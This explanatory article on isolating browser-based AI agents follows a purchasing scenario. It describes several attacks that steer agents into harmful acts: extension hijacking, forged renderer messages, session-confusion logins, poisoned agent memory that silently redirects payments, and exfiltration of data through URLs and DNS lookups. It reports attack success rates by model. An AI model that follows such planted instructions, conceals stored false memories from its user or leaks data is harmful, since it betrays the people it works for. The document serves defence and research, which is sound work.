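An extension works across the tabs of a profile, so a malicious one can reach tabs that are separated only by name. Such an extension may also be able to take over the AI assistant, as the security company Forever Security showed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports the findings, which are known as BragJack and cover five products.

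| Result of the attack | Products affected |
|---|---|
| Control of the AI agent | Comet, Edge, Opera Neon, Claude in Chrome |
| Reading files on the computer | Chrome, Comet |
| Taking screenshots | Chrome, Comet |
| Reading the browsing history | Comet |
| Using the camera and microphone | Chrome |

The attacker's extension already had to be running in the victim's browser. It needed two common permissions, one to change web pages (which ad blockers also use) and one to change the browser's network traffic. These were researchers' demonstrations, and The Hacker News reports no attacks on real users.

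The five products have a similar design, in which the part of the assistant that acts in the browser takes commands from a trusted page on the maker's website. An extension isn't supposed to control the browser, but it is allowed to change web pages, including the trusted one, so it could send commands as if they came from the maker. Unlike in prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to treat a page's text as an instruction. In one demonstration described in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026), the agent summarised the user's emails and sent the summary out.

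Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome are based on Forever Security's account, which also lists a reward from each maker.

A similar flaw had already become public in May. IANS's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports that LayerX researchers found that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could send instructions to Claude's extension. The agent then acted as the logged-in user and could extract emails and files.

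Some users install malicious extensions. Microsoft investigated one listed in the Chrome Web Store as an AI productivity tool. It collected the URLs users visited and the contents of their AI chats. Edge also accepts extensions from that store, so a single listing reached both Chrome and Edge users.

BragJack doesn't show that an extension can take over Playwright or agent-browser, which receive their commands from a local program, not a trusted web page. But an extension allowed to change every page can already alter what an agent using these tools reads, and it can click "Approve" on the billing site without involving the agent. A built-in assistant adds powers that web pages don't have, such as reading files.

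BragJack depends on a malicious extension running in the same profile as the agent. Giving the agent a separate profile without the extension removes that condition for that agent, but a pinned tab doesn't, because the extension still runs in the same profile. Separate profiles give limited protection once an attack can read files. The hijacked agent in Comet could read any file on the computer, which would include files in other profiles' directories.

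### Separate stores and accounts for the three tabs

In the purchasing example, "suppliers" has the strongest case for its own store. Strangers can write on its pages, and the research needs no login. "Billing" should also be separate from "mail", because anyone can send the user an email and a misled agent in a shared store could go straight to the invoices. With agent-browser, the user could replace the three tabs with three browser sessions:

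```
agent-browser --session suppliers open https://catalogue.example
agent-browser --session mail --profile ./mail open https://mail.example
agent-browser --session billing --profile ./billing open https://billing.example
```

This starts three browsers. "Suppliers" begins empty and forgets everything when it closes, while the other two keep their logins for the week.

"Mail" and "billing" also need accounts separate from the user's own. Otherwise, even if the browsers keep their cookies apart, an agent could request a password reset for the billing site in "suppliers", open the link that arrives in "mail" and choose a new password. Using a purchasing mailbox that no other account relies on for recovery prevents this. For "billing", the user could create an account that can prepare invoices but can't approve them or change where a payment goes. The user would then approve the invoices from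 another account. "Suppliers" needs an account only if a catalogue requires one, and that account should preferably have its own password instead of using single sign-on.

An agent that runs all three browser sessions can still move between them. If it is misled while reading a catalogue, it can use the billing login just by putting `--session billing` in its next command. The separate stores protect much more when each session has its own agent and the surrounding software rejects that agent's commands if they name any other session.

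## Containers and virtual machines around the browser

Separate profiles keep logins apart, but a program that can read the user's files can usually read every profile. Running the browser in a container or virtual machine can block its access to the rest of the computer. On a cloud service, this can also isolate one customer's browser from another's. Neither a container nor a virtual machine limits what the agent can do on a site where it is logged in.

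### The sandbox inside the browser

Chrome already has its own sandbox. A privileged browser process manages windows, files and network connections, while separate renderer processes display the pages and run their scripts. On Windows, according to Chromium, a renderer has so few rights that it gets almost everything it uses from the browser process. In reply to Jiang (2023), *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?*, the Chromium developer Matt Denton said that the renderer doesn't access files directly on Linux either.

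Site isolation adds a second limit by allowing each renderer process to access data from only one site, as Chromium's *process model and site isolation* explains. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, the sandbox protects local files and devices, while site isolation protects other websites.

Containers and virtual machines are used around the browser because browsers have bugs. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker will sometimes take over a renderer and run any code there. If a catalogue page did this in the "suppliers" tab of an ordinary browser, it would still need a second flaw to escape the sandbox and read the laptop's files or the invoices open in "billing".

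### When a page takes over its renderer

Adding an agent can remove the need for that second flaw, because the agent already has permission to work across sites. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined two open-source browsers with built-in agents and seven Chrome extensions. All nine had a similar design:

1. The user types an instruction into a task panel, which the software trusts.
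2. The panel sends the instruction in an internal message to a trusted process, which passes it to the model.
3. The trusted process reads and operates pages with the help of small scripts inside them. Those scripts run in the same renderers as the untrusted pages.

The trusted process didn't check whether an instruction had come from the task panel. An attacker who controlled a renderer could therefore send a forged message, and the agent would treat it as the user's instruction. The attacker could also request data stored by the agent's software, such as past conversations.

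The attack works only if the agent opens the attacker's page and that page exploits a memory flaw in the browser to take over its renderer.

| What the attacker could do | Systems affected, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Make the agent read web pages | 8 |
| Make the agent open a chosen address | 5 |
| Make the agent click buttons and enter text | 3 |
| Read the user's key for the AI model service | 7 |
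| Read stored conversations directly | 5 |
| Read the user's name or email address | 3 |

WebPilot, the exception in the first row, can do little more than summarise pages, but it still leaked stored data. Only BrowserOS, Nanobrowser and Eko could click and type. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a paper on a test copy of a conference submission site and sent its abstract to the attacker's server. In another, Nanobrowser sent a phishing email from the victim's Gmail account. An agent with the same abilities could also approve an invoice.

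Lee and colleagues ran these tests on an old version of Chromium with known flaws, so the same exploit wouldn't work on an updated browser. But from 2023 to 2025, new flaws that let an attacker run code in a renderer appeared in Chrome at least once every two months on average. A week-long job increases the exposure because Chrome can't use an update until it restarts.

The main fix is for the trusted process to reject instructions that don't come from the task panel. It can identify them because the browser process labels each internal message with the sender's origin, which a renderer can't change. The software should also block renderers from its storage and give them only harmless entries, such as the colour theme.

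BrowserOS had fixed the reported problems when the paper was written, and the other makers had not yet replied. BrowserOS had also changed its design so that a server on the user's computer received the instructions. The researchers found that a web page could send forged instructions to this server without exploiting any memory flaw, so the new design made the attack easier.

Checking the sender doesn't stop ordinary prompt injection, so Lee and colleagues added a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's request and the agent's plan. They also stopped BrowserOS from using page text to make its plan. In a test with 100 tasks, the injection success rate fell from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser.

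BrowserOS completed 14% of its tasks with the defence, down from 20% without it, while Nanobrowser went from 27% to 29%. The injected text was only an instruction to visit a web address. The researchers adapted it to get around the products' existing defences, but they report no attacks designed to fool the second model, so the zeros may be optimistic.

### What a container or virtual machine adds

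The forged-message attack stays inside the browser, so a container or virtual machine around the browser wouldn't stop it. The outer layer helps when an attack escapes the browser, or when a misled agent runs a harmful program on the same machine.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files and network, but the programs normally share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Northflank, a hosting company, warns that an attacker who escapes through a kernel flaw can reach the host and potentially everything else running on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start quickly enough for each browser session to have its own.

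A container or virtual machine protects only what the user leaves outside it. If the user shares the laptop's documents folder with the container so that the agent can upload files, other programs in the container can read the folder too.

Running Chrome in a container is a poor reason to turn off Chrome's own sandbox. People sometimes do this because the container withholds permissions that Chrome needs. Without the sandbox, a page that takes over a renderer may be able to read the profile and its logins without leaving the container.

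### Separate machines at AWS and Cloudflare

AWS runs each browser session in its own microVM, with separate processing, memory and files, according to its *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser*. When the session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory so that the next customer can't recover anything from it.

In the purchasing example, the user could run "mail", "suppliers" and "billing" in three such sessions. An attacker who gained access to every file in the "suppliers" machine wouldn't find the billing profile there. A form in "suppliers" also couldn't upload an invoice downloaded in "billing" unless the agent's software copied it across.

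Some data can outlast the microVM. If the customer turns on recording, AWS saves page changes, user actions and network events in the customer's own storage, so a recording of "billing" could contain every invoice the agent opened. Anyone who can read the recordings can read the invoices without logging in to the billing site.

AWS also lets a person disconnect the agent's controls while typing a password. This keeps the password from the model, but the agent can still use the logged-in session afterward.

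Cloudflare runs its remote Chromium browsers in containers, each inside its own virtual machine. To save time, it keeps a pool of browsers running and assigns one when a customer asks. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) explains that its old record of free browsers could be about 30 seconds out of date, so a browser might look available after another request had claimed it. Cloudflare replaced the record with a database that finds and claims a browser in a single step, so two requests can't get the same one. Keeping customers apart therefore depends on assigning browsers correctly as well as on the virtual machines.

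A virtual machine doesn't separate agents that share one browser inside it. According to Cloudflare's *Browser* documentation, conversations that share a browser also share cookies and logins, even when each has its own tabs.

### Kitesurf and isolates

Cloudflare also has a browser, Kitesurf, that doesn't need a virtual machine for each session. Cloudflare's Workers platform separates programs with isolates, separate areas of memory inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. One process can hold many isolates, so they use far fewer resources than virtual machines. Chromium is too large to run in isolates, as Cloudflare acknowledged in *Containers at the edge*, so the company built Kitesurf as a smaller browser in 2026.

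*Introducing Kitesurf*, by Martinho, Constant and colleagues, describes how Kitesurf divides its work between components. Each new page gets a fresh isolate that holds the page and runs its scripts. A second component draws the image and keeps no page data. A third receives the agent's commands and stores the browser session's state.

Only one component can connect to the internet. It enforces the rules on requests between origins, keeps each page's cookies separate and blocks requests that break its policy. If a hostile script bypassed the checks inside its own page, it would still have to send its requests through this component.

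Isolates generally provide a weaker boundary than virtual machines because they depend on V8 working correctly, and at least one of the flaws that Lee and colleagues exploited was in V8. But isolates can save a lot of memory. In Cloudflare's tests, taking a screenshot used 58 MiB in Kitesurf and 271 MiB in Chromium, although Kitesurf took 1.8 times as long.

The "suppliers" tab could use Kitesurf to read public catalogue pages, and a comment planted there couldn't misuse a login because that browser would hold none. Kitesurf isn't suitable for the "mail" or "billing" tabs, because Cloudflare's *Kitesurf* page advises against long-running sessions with logins. Kitesurf was released as open source on 13 November 2026, according to Copes in *Kitesurf*, so a company can now run its own copy.

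### Sandboxes for scripts that the agent writes

Some agents control the browser by writing short scripts, which could access the user's files if they ran directly on a laptop. The tool dev-browser runs these scripts in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. QuickJS is compiled to WebAssembly, a format that confines a program to its own memory. The scripts can use the browser functions that dev-browser provides, but they can't start other programs or freely read the disk.

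LangChain's *Agent Architecture* notes that the same combination protects the host but "says nothing about what it's allowed to do". For example, a sandboxed script can't open a spreadsheet on the desktop, but it can click "Approve" on the billing site in the user's own Chrome.

Cloudflare runs each piece of browser code from the model in a new isolate with no network access. The code can reach the outside only through the browser, and Cloudflare blocks a few commands, such as the one that closes the whole browser. Because the browser has network access, a script could still leak data through it. For example, it could read an invoice and then open a URL on an attacker's site that includes the invoice number.

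### The remote-debugging port

A debugging port can let other programs bypass these sandboxes. When a tool starts Chrome with the `--remote-debugging-port` option, Chrome accepts DevTools commands on a local port without a password. According to agent-browser, any local process can connect to that port and take full control of the browser.

Thieves have used Chrome's remote debugging option to steal cookies. Harris (2025) announced in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that, from version 136, Chrome would ignore the option for its default data directory. A tool now has to name a different directory, which has its own encryption key, so malware can't use the option to open the user's everyday profile and extract its cookies. The change doesn't protect an agent's separate profile. If the user logs in to the billing site there and leaves the port open, any program on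 the laptop can use that login.

If the user exposes the browser's control port outside its container or virtual machine, any program that can reach the port can control the browser without escaping a sandbox. An agent that can run its own commands on the same machine as the browser could also connect to the port, bypassing any limits in its usual browser tool.

The safest choice for a tool that starts its own browser is usually `--remote-debugging-pipe`, which gives the tool a private connection to Chrome instead of an open port. AWS's examples for remote browsers send authentication headers when connecting.

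### The billing login in a virtual machine

Suppose the user moves "billing" to a virtual machine in the cloud and logs in there. The laptop no longer holds the billing cookie, and the agent's browser can't read the laptop's files. A supplier then sends an invoice with an injected instruction to change the bank account for future payments.

1. The agent opens the invoice inside the virtual machine, and its text enters the interaction history.
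2. The model treats the text as an instruction, opens the payment settings and enters the new account number.
3. The browser sends the change with the login cookie attached. The billing server accepts it, as it would from the user's laptop.
4. The browser session ends, and the cloud service destroys the virtual machine with its cookies and files.
5. On Friday, the company pays the supplier's next invoice, and the money goes to the wrong account.

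The virtual machine worked as intended. Nothing on the laptop changed, and no other customer's browser was affected. The damage was on the billing server, which the virtual machine doesn't protect. The third step would have failed under an account without permission to change payment details, even in an ordinary browser on the laptop.

Destroying the virtual machine doesn't necessarily end the login either. An attacker who copied the cookie beforehand could keep using it elsewhere until it expired or the billing site cancelled it.

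## Logins and memory carried from one task to the next

Deleting a browser or its virtual machine doesn't always stop it from affecting later tasks. A saved file may still contain the login, and the agent may have written down something it read.

The browser stores site data, including logins, while the agent's software separately stores agent memory, the notes or summaries that the agent rereads in later tasks. Clearing one usually leaves the other untouched. In the purchasing example, the user could delete every cookie on Thursday night, and on Friday the agent could still follow a payment rule that it noted on Tuesday. If the user deleted the notes instead, the browser would still be logged in to the billing site.

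Some agents also keep their interaction history from one task to the next. According to *AgentTell* (2026), which tested agents on 100 tasks, an agent's choices on one website can then reveal private information from another, even without an attack. Starting a new conversation for each task removes the history, but the agent still loads whatever it saved to memory.

### What a state file contains

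A tool that closes the browser overnight can save the logins first. Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* describes a `state-save` command that writes cookies and local storage to a single file. If the user is logged in to the billing site, a shortened version of the file might look like this:

```
{
  "cookies": [
    {"name": "SID", "value": "31d4d96e407aad42", "domain": "billing.example"}
  ],
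  "origins": [
    {"origin": "https://billing.example",
     "localStorage": [{"name": "language", "value": "en"}]}
  ]
}
```

The next morning, `state-load` puts these values into a new browser, and the billing site opens without asking for a password. Anyone who copies the file can usually do the same on another computer, because most servers check the cookie's value and not which machine sent it.

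The file therefore works like a password. It also gets past two-factor authentication, since the user has already completed that step. agent-browser recommends importing a login from Chrome as the fastest way around such checks. A stolen file may still work after the user changes the password, because some sites keep existing logins valid.

By default, agent-browser saves these tokens as plain text. Its guidance is for users to keep the files out of version control. Otherwise, a coding agent that uploads the whole project folder could publish the billing login along with the code.

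Like a copied profile, a state file imported from the user's everyday Chrome browser may hold more logins than the task needs. The `state show` command lists the cookies and sites in a saved file, so the user can check the file before giving it to an agent.

### Autosave, encryption and expiry in agent-browser

agent-browser saves a named session's logins only if the user adds `--restore`:

```
agent-browser --session billing --restore open https://billing.example
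```

Suppose the user logs in on Monday and the agent works until 6 p.m.

1. While the browser is open, the tool saves its cookies and local storage at most once every 30 seconds.
2. It keeps saving after the agent stops, because a page may renew its login token in the background.
3. At 7 p.m., after an hour without commands, the browser closes and the tool saves once more. The open tabs are gone, but the state file remains.
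4. On Tuesday morning, the same command loads the file before it opens the billing site, and the agent is logged in again.

The idle timeout closes the browser without logging the user out. Someone who copied the state file at 8 p.m. could still use the login that night. Three separate time limits apply:

| Time limit | Default | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Idle timeout | 1 hour | The state file and the login on the site's server |
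| Expiry of the state file | 30 days | The login, if the site still accepts it |
| Lifetime of the login | Chosen by the site | A state file that no longer works |

None of these limits depends on whether the task is finished. If the agent pays the last invoice on Tuesday, the file may remain usable for weeks. The user can shorten the expiry, for example to seven days, but it's better to log out when the job ends and then run `agent-browser state clear billing`.

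agent-browser can encrypt state files with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that also detects changes to the file. The user supplies the key in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit when they start. Encryption helps if someone steals a backup or a laptop that is switched off. It does little to restrain a misled agent, which can use the logged-in browser without opening the file and may be able to read the key if it runs its own commands.

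Autosave can also replace a working login with an empty one if a site logs the agent out overnight. To prevent this, the user can specify text that must appear after a restore. By default, the tool turns autosave off if that text is missing. The company's account name is a better choice than a word like "Dashboard", which would appear in anyone's account.

Another option is to save a clean login once and then set `--restore-save never`. Each task would then start from the same saved copy, and later cookie changes wouldn't carry over. But the copy would miss renewed tokens, so the user might have to log in again during the week.

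### Who decides that a login should last?

Cloudflare's older tools for browser agents had three modes for keeping or discarding a browser between runs. In one-shot mode, the default, each run got a new browser that closed at the end. In reuse mode, several runs shared a named browser until the developer's software closed it or it expired. In dynamic mode, a run started with a temporary browser, which the model could keep, for instance after logging in to a site.

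Dynamic mode is convenient because the model can identify when a login would be worth keeping. But if the model has just read a hostile page, an injected instruction could cause it to keep a browser that would otherwise have disappeared, along with a login that a later task could misuse.

Cloudflare had deprecated these tools by November 2026, although they still work. Their replacement keeps logins between an agent's turns by default, until the browser has been idle for 10 minutes. A developer who wants a fresh browser for each task has to call `browser.close()` or choose a shorter idle limit. This takes the decision away from the model but also reverses the default. A developer who switches from one-shot mode without adding a call to close the browser could carry logins between tasks without noticing.

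The user can log in through Live View, a link that lets a person control the agent's browser. The model then continues on its next turn with the new login in place. Logging in doesn't necessarily mean the user agrees to let the next task use the account too. A developer could ask then whether the login is for one task or for the whole week, and close the browser when that period ends. The user can answer this better than the model, because the user knows what the account can do and would bear any loss.

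### What the previous task leaves behind

Services that run many agents sometimes reuse browsers because starting a new one can take several seconds. *Browser Agent Session Bleed*, on tianpan.co, describes how this can expose one customer's account to another. The first customer's task ends, and the browser goes back into a pool still logged in. The next customer's agent then opens the same business site and gets the first customer's account. The logs look normal because every page loaded and every click worked.

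The blog post doesn't name a company where this happened, but the problem follows directly from how cookies work.

Clearing the cookies isn't enough. Playwright, for example, has separate commands for clearing cookies, local storage and `sessionStorage`, and tianpan.co warns that many home-made resets miss the less familiar kinds of data. A full reset has to deal with all of these:

| What may remain | What could happen in the next task |
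|---|---|
| Cookies | The agent acts in the previous user's account |
| Local storage and IndexedDB | A site finds an old login token there |
| `sessionStorage` in open tabs | A page continues the previous user's work |
| Service workers and caches | The browser shows saved private pages without asking the server |
| Extension data | A password manager offers the previous user's passwords |
| Saved form data | The agent submits the wrong address or card number |
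| Downloaded files | The agent uploads another user's invoice |
| Headers and passwords set in the tool | The browser sends an old access token |
| State files | The next restore brings the old logins back |

Starting each task with a new profile, or a new browser context in a clean browser, prevents data inside the browser from carrying over from earlier tasks, but downloads, state files and anything else stored outside the browser can still carry over.

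The order of the steps also matters:

1. Log out of each site while the browser still has its cookies. Once they are gone, the browser can't tell the server which login to end, and a stolen copy may keep working.
2. Close the browser and delete its context or profile.
3. Delete the state files and downloads. With `--restore`, agent-browser saves when the browser closes, so a state file deleted before then could come back.
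4. Start a new interaction history, and delete or review the agent's memory.

Some data can survive this reset. Cloudflare keeps recordings for 30 days if the developer turned recording on. Its browsers can also have internal addresses, such as `preview.internal`, that open a folder or program on the agent's side. If the developer lets the model choose what an address opens, that choice remains when a new browser replaces the old one, so a misled agent could change what that address opens in a later task.

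### Session confusion

A leftover login usually belongs to an earlier user, but an attacker can also plant one. Trail of Bits, a security company, calls this session confusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. Its researchers built a web page containing a prompt injection and a login link for an account they controlled. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page, it opened the link and silently logged the user in to that account.

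The attack works only if a site accepts login links, the agent opens addresses it finds on pages, and the agent's browser shares its cookies with the user's later work. Trail of Bits didn't name the affected browsers because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

In the purchasing example, the attacker could open an account on the same billing site and plant the link in a supplier forum. If all three tabs share cookies, opening the link in "suppliers" also switches "billing" to the attacker's account. The agent then uploads the company's invoices to that account, and the attacker can read them by logging in normally, without the company's password or cookie.

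Autosave could make the mix-up last, because agent-browser might replace the company's saved login with the attacker's within about 30 seconds. A restore check for the company's account name should catch this the next morning, but by then the company's saved login may be gone and the invoices may already be in the wrong account. The agent's software should therefore check the account name before every upload or payment, not only after a restart.

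Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's browsing tools in a separate browser that can't use or change the user's cookies. This is less convenient, because the user has to log in again there if a task needs an account. A separate cookie store for the "suppliers" tab would keep the attacker's login out of "billing", but it wouldn't help if the link were in an invoice the agent opened in "billing".

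The researchers also found that some agents add the pages they visit to the user's browsing history. A hostile page could fill the history with illegal websites, and the entries would remain after the task ended.

### Instructions planted in agent memory

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of planted instructions on browser agents. They used two open-source agents, Browser-use and Agent-E, with the now outdated model GPT-4o. The attacker could change the agent's stored context, but not the user's request or the web pages. In a real system, an attacker might do this through insecure storage or a malicious browser extension.

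The researchers added a safety warning to the prompt and labelled web content as data. With these defences, most ordinary prompt injections failed. But labels on web pages don't help when the agent reads an instruction as part of its own plan. When the researchers added steps to the stored context that led naturally from the user's task to the attacker's goal, Agent-E still leaked personal data in 46% of tests and Browser-use in 63%.

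A newer University of Washington study, *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), tested Codex and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which keep their memory in ordinary text files. Both can load an instruction file automatically at the start of each task, and that file can tell them to read others. The researchers planted one of three malicious rules in these files and then gave the agent a harmless task. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule, with 10 trials for each figure.

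| Model | Write code that exposes a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The results show that a model can refuse an obviously dangerous rule and still follow one that looks like a routine preference. The columns don't show which goal is easiest to achieve, because each rule was in a different file. Newer models might behave differently.

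The researchers also ran longer sequences, with an unrelated task between two test tasks. When both test tasks involved the same malicious rule, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of the first tasks and all of the second. The first task had often left the malicious code in the project, and the agent seemed less suspicious of code that was already there.

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but it left the rule in the file every time, so a weaker model that took over the project could follow the rule. GPT-5.2 didn't install the flawed package, but in one case it moved the instruction into the file that loads automatically, where an agent would be more likely to read it in later tasks.

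In other sequences, the two test tasks involved different rules. GPT-5.5 installed the flawed package in half the trials when the package attack came first, but never when it came after the private-key attack. The obvious private-key attack may have led the model to treat the next rule with more caution.

Gadgil and colleagues planted all the rules by hand. In early attempts, they couldn't easily get the agents to copy malicious text from outside sources into their own memory files. They therefore measured what happens after an attacker reaches the memory, not how often an ordinary web page can reach it.

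### How pages and emails get into memory

Other researchers have tested that earlier step. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways for outside text to enter memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The agent has a general instruction to save useful facts, and it judges the text to be useful.
- The agent shortens a long interaction history into a summary that includes the attacker's text.
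- The agent turns a finished job into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker added.

The researchers compared two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model. OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34% of tests and Hermes in 67%. The stored content influenced a later task in 17% of cases with OpenClaw and 65% with Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every conversation, whereas OpenClaw has to search its memory. Features that help an agent remember the user's preferences can therefore also make it easier to poison.

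Filters for prompt injection caught only some of these attacks. The best one detected 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but fewer than half of those that looked like ordinary information. For example, a false statement about where to send payments for a supplier may contain no instruction.

An attack through the "mail" tab may need only one message. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write emails that plant false memories. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, left it out of its reply to the user and later behaved differently because of it. The emails succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on a Claude Code system with Sonnet 4.6.

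These rates seem to conflict with the difficulty that Gadgil and colleagues had, but they made only preliminary attempts, while Zhang and colleagues optimised their emails on a local copy of a similar agent. An attacker who prepares carefully may succeed where a simple injection fails. The user may also have little chance to notice the attack, because some agents check the inbox on a schedule and message the user only if they find something important.

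### When the original page is gone

Deleting a malicious page or email doesn't remove what the agent learned from it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as summarising an expense claim. The agent first read an imported document with a false rule about where the money should go. The researchers then removed the document, kept the agent's memory and made an ordinary request in a new conversation.

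Agents that had stored a malicious rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In tasks about payment destinations, the average was 78%. The agents usually completed the rest of the work correctly, so the user could receive a normal-looking summary with the wrong recipient.

The test made the first step easier than it would often be in practice, because the user told the agent to adopt the document's conventions. The researchers also checked only what the agent wrote and made no real payments. The results matter most for users who ask an agent to learn a company's procedures from documents that outsiders can edit.

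Instructions in images can also become rules in an agent's memory. In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 5.5, a seller's image contained an instruction to remember to rank a poor product first. The agent ranked that product first in 40% of later tasks, compared with 2.5% after an image without the instruction.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single piece of malicious text through longer series of tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. With a basic attack, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When they tailored the text to each system, the range rose to 9% to 46%.

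Some task series mixed office work, travel, banking and messaging, and used one memory for all of them. The malicious text still affected later tasks, mostly in the area the attacker had targeted. The effect weakened when the memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations, because the malicious text had to compete with them. One system then showed no effect. In another, the agent followed the attacker in only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the series included at least one such failure, and one may be enough to do harm when the task is a payment.

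The malicious text could also spread, because an agent that acted on it sometimes saved a record of what it had done, creating a second memory with the same false rule. Deleting the original note might leave the rule in the second memory.

### What "billing" inherits on day five

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent reads a forum page in "suppliers". A planted comment claims that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent saves this as a useful fact. On Friday, a new task in "billing" asks the agent to prepare that supplier's payment. What it inherits depends on which stores the tasks share:

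| Setup | Logins from "suppliers" | Notes from "suppliers" |
|---|---|---|
| One browser, one memory | Yes | Yes |
| Separate browsers, one memory | No | Yes |
| One browser, separate memories | Yes | No |
| Separate browsers, separate memories | No | No |

The setup in the second row isolates the tasks only partly, though it is easy to mistake for full isolation. The "billing" browser has its own cookies and has never opened the forum, but the agent remembers the false account number and can still enter it. Deleting the "suppliers" profile on Thursday wouldn't erase that memory.

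Separate memories would prevent this, but the billing task may need some of the research, such as which supplier the company chose and at what price. The user could let the "suppliers" task pass on a short order list with fixed fields for the supplier, product, quantity and price. The list would have no field for payment details. The agent would take those details from the supplier's existing record on the billing site, and a person would confirm any change to those details by calling a number the company already had.

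If the tasks must share a memory, they shouldn't all have the same permission to change it. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to important instruction files, and suggest letting less trusted files supply facts but not override safety rules. This would stop the forum comment from becoming a general payment rule, but a false bank account could still look like an ordinary fact, so the user would need to keep payment details out of the shared memory.

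If the user discovers the false note on Friday, they should delete it, then search the memory for copies and check the order list and any drafts the agent has written since Tuesday. They should also check the supplier's record on the billing site, because the agent may have already saved the new account number there.

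## How an agent moves data between sites

The model can type anything still in its interaction history into the next page, so an agent can carry data from one site to another without a saved login or a stored note. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to scripts.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the barrier between two sites may then be only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The argument has three premises:

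1. The agent can read private data on site A.
2. The agent can send data to site B.
3. Text on site B can steer the agent.

If all three are true, anyone who can write on site B may be able to get data from site A. In the purchasing example, site A could be the billing site and site B a supplier's catalogue. A comment planted in the catalogue might get the agent to copy an invoice, even though a script there couldn't read one.

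### Reading from one site and sending to another

How much an agent can read depends partly on where its browser runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that run as an extension in the user's own browser, in a new browser on the user's computer, or in a remote browser. Only the extension starts with all the user's logins. This matters less in the purchasing job, because the user has to log in to the billing site with any of the three, and the agent can then read the invoices.

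An agent can send data by opening a web address that contains it, without filling in a form. Trail of Bits got data out even when the agent was limited to approved sites, using search queries and domain-name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a site's server. An attacker may be able to observe those lookups if they aren't encrypted.

An agent that handles invoices and researches suppliers can therefore almost always do both. Removing either ability would stop the leak, but also most of the agent's work. The argument depends mainly on how easily a page can steer the agent.

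### How often a page can steer the agent

In 2025, Shapira and colleagues tested four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, with malicious instructions disguised as help with the user's task. An attacker only had to be able to post content, such as a comment, on a public website. The attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts, depending on the attacker's goal.

Newer models resist attacks much better, but unevenly. In Anthropic's browser tests from July 2026, attacks succeeded without extra safeguards 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5, 29.7% against Mythos 5, and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The choice of model can therefore change the risk by a factor of about 30.

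Safeguards around the model lower the rate further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran with Auto Mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

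Even a low attack success rate matters in a job that lasts a week. If the agent read 20 planted texts and each had an independent 3.7% chance of working, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one worked. At 0.93% each, the chance would still be about 17%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2% if each scenario counts as one independent test.

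### Trail of Bits' four trust zones

Trail of Bits describes the same problem as data crossing between four zones that should trust each other only in limited ways:

- The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state, including the interaction history.
- Third-party servers run the model, if the user doesn't run it locally.
- Browsing origins are the websites where the user has private data. Each one is a separate zone.
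- The external network is the rest of the internet, including sites and documents that an attacker controls.

An agent's tools move data between these zones. The researchers name four kinds of violation, and each has a counterpart in the purchasing example.

| Violation | How the data moves | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads a planted comment in "suppliers" |
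| CTX_IN | From a website with private data into the chat context | The agent reads an invoice in "billing" |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into the user's data on a website or in the browser | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the external network | The agent submits a form on a supplier's site |

Each of these can occur during normal work. Reading an invoice counts as CTX_IN even when the user asked for it, and it also sends the invoice to the company that runs the model. The serious attacks combine several violations.

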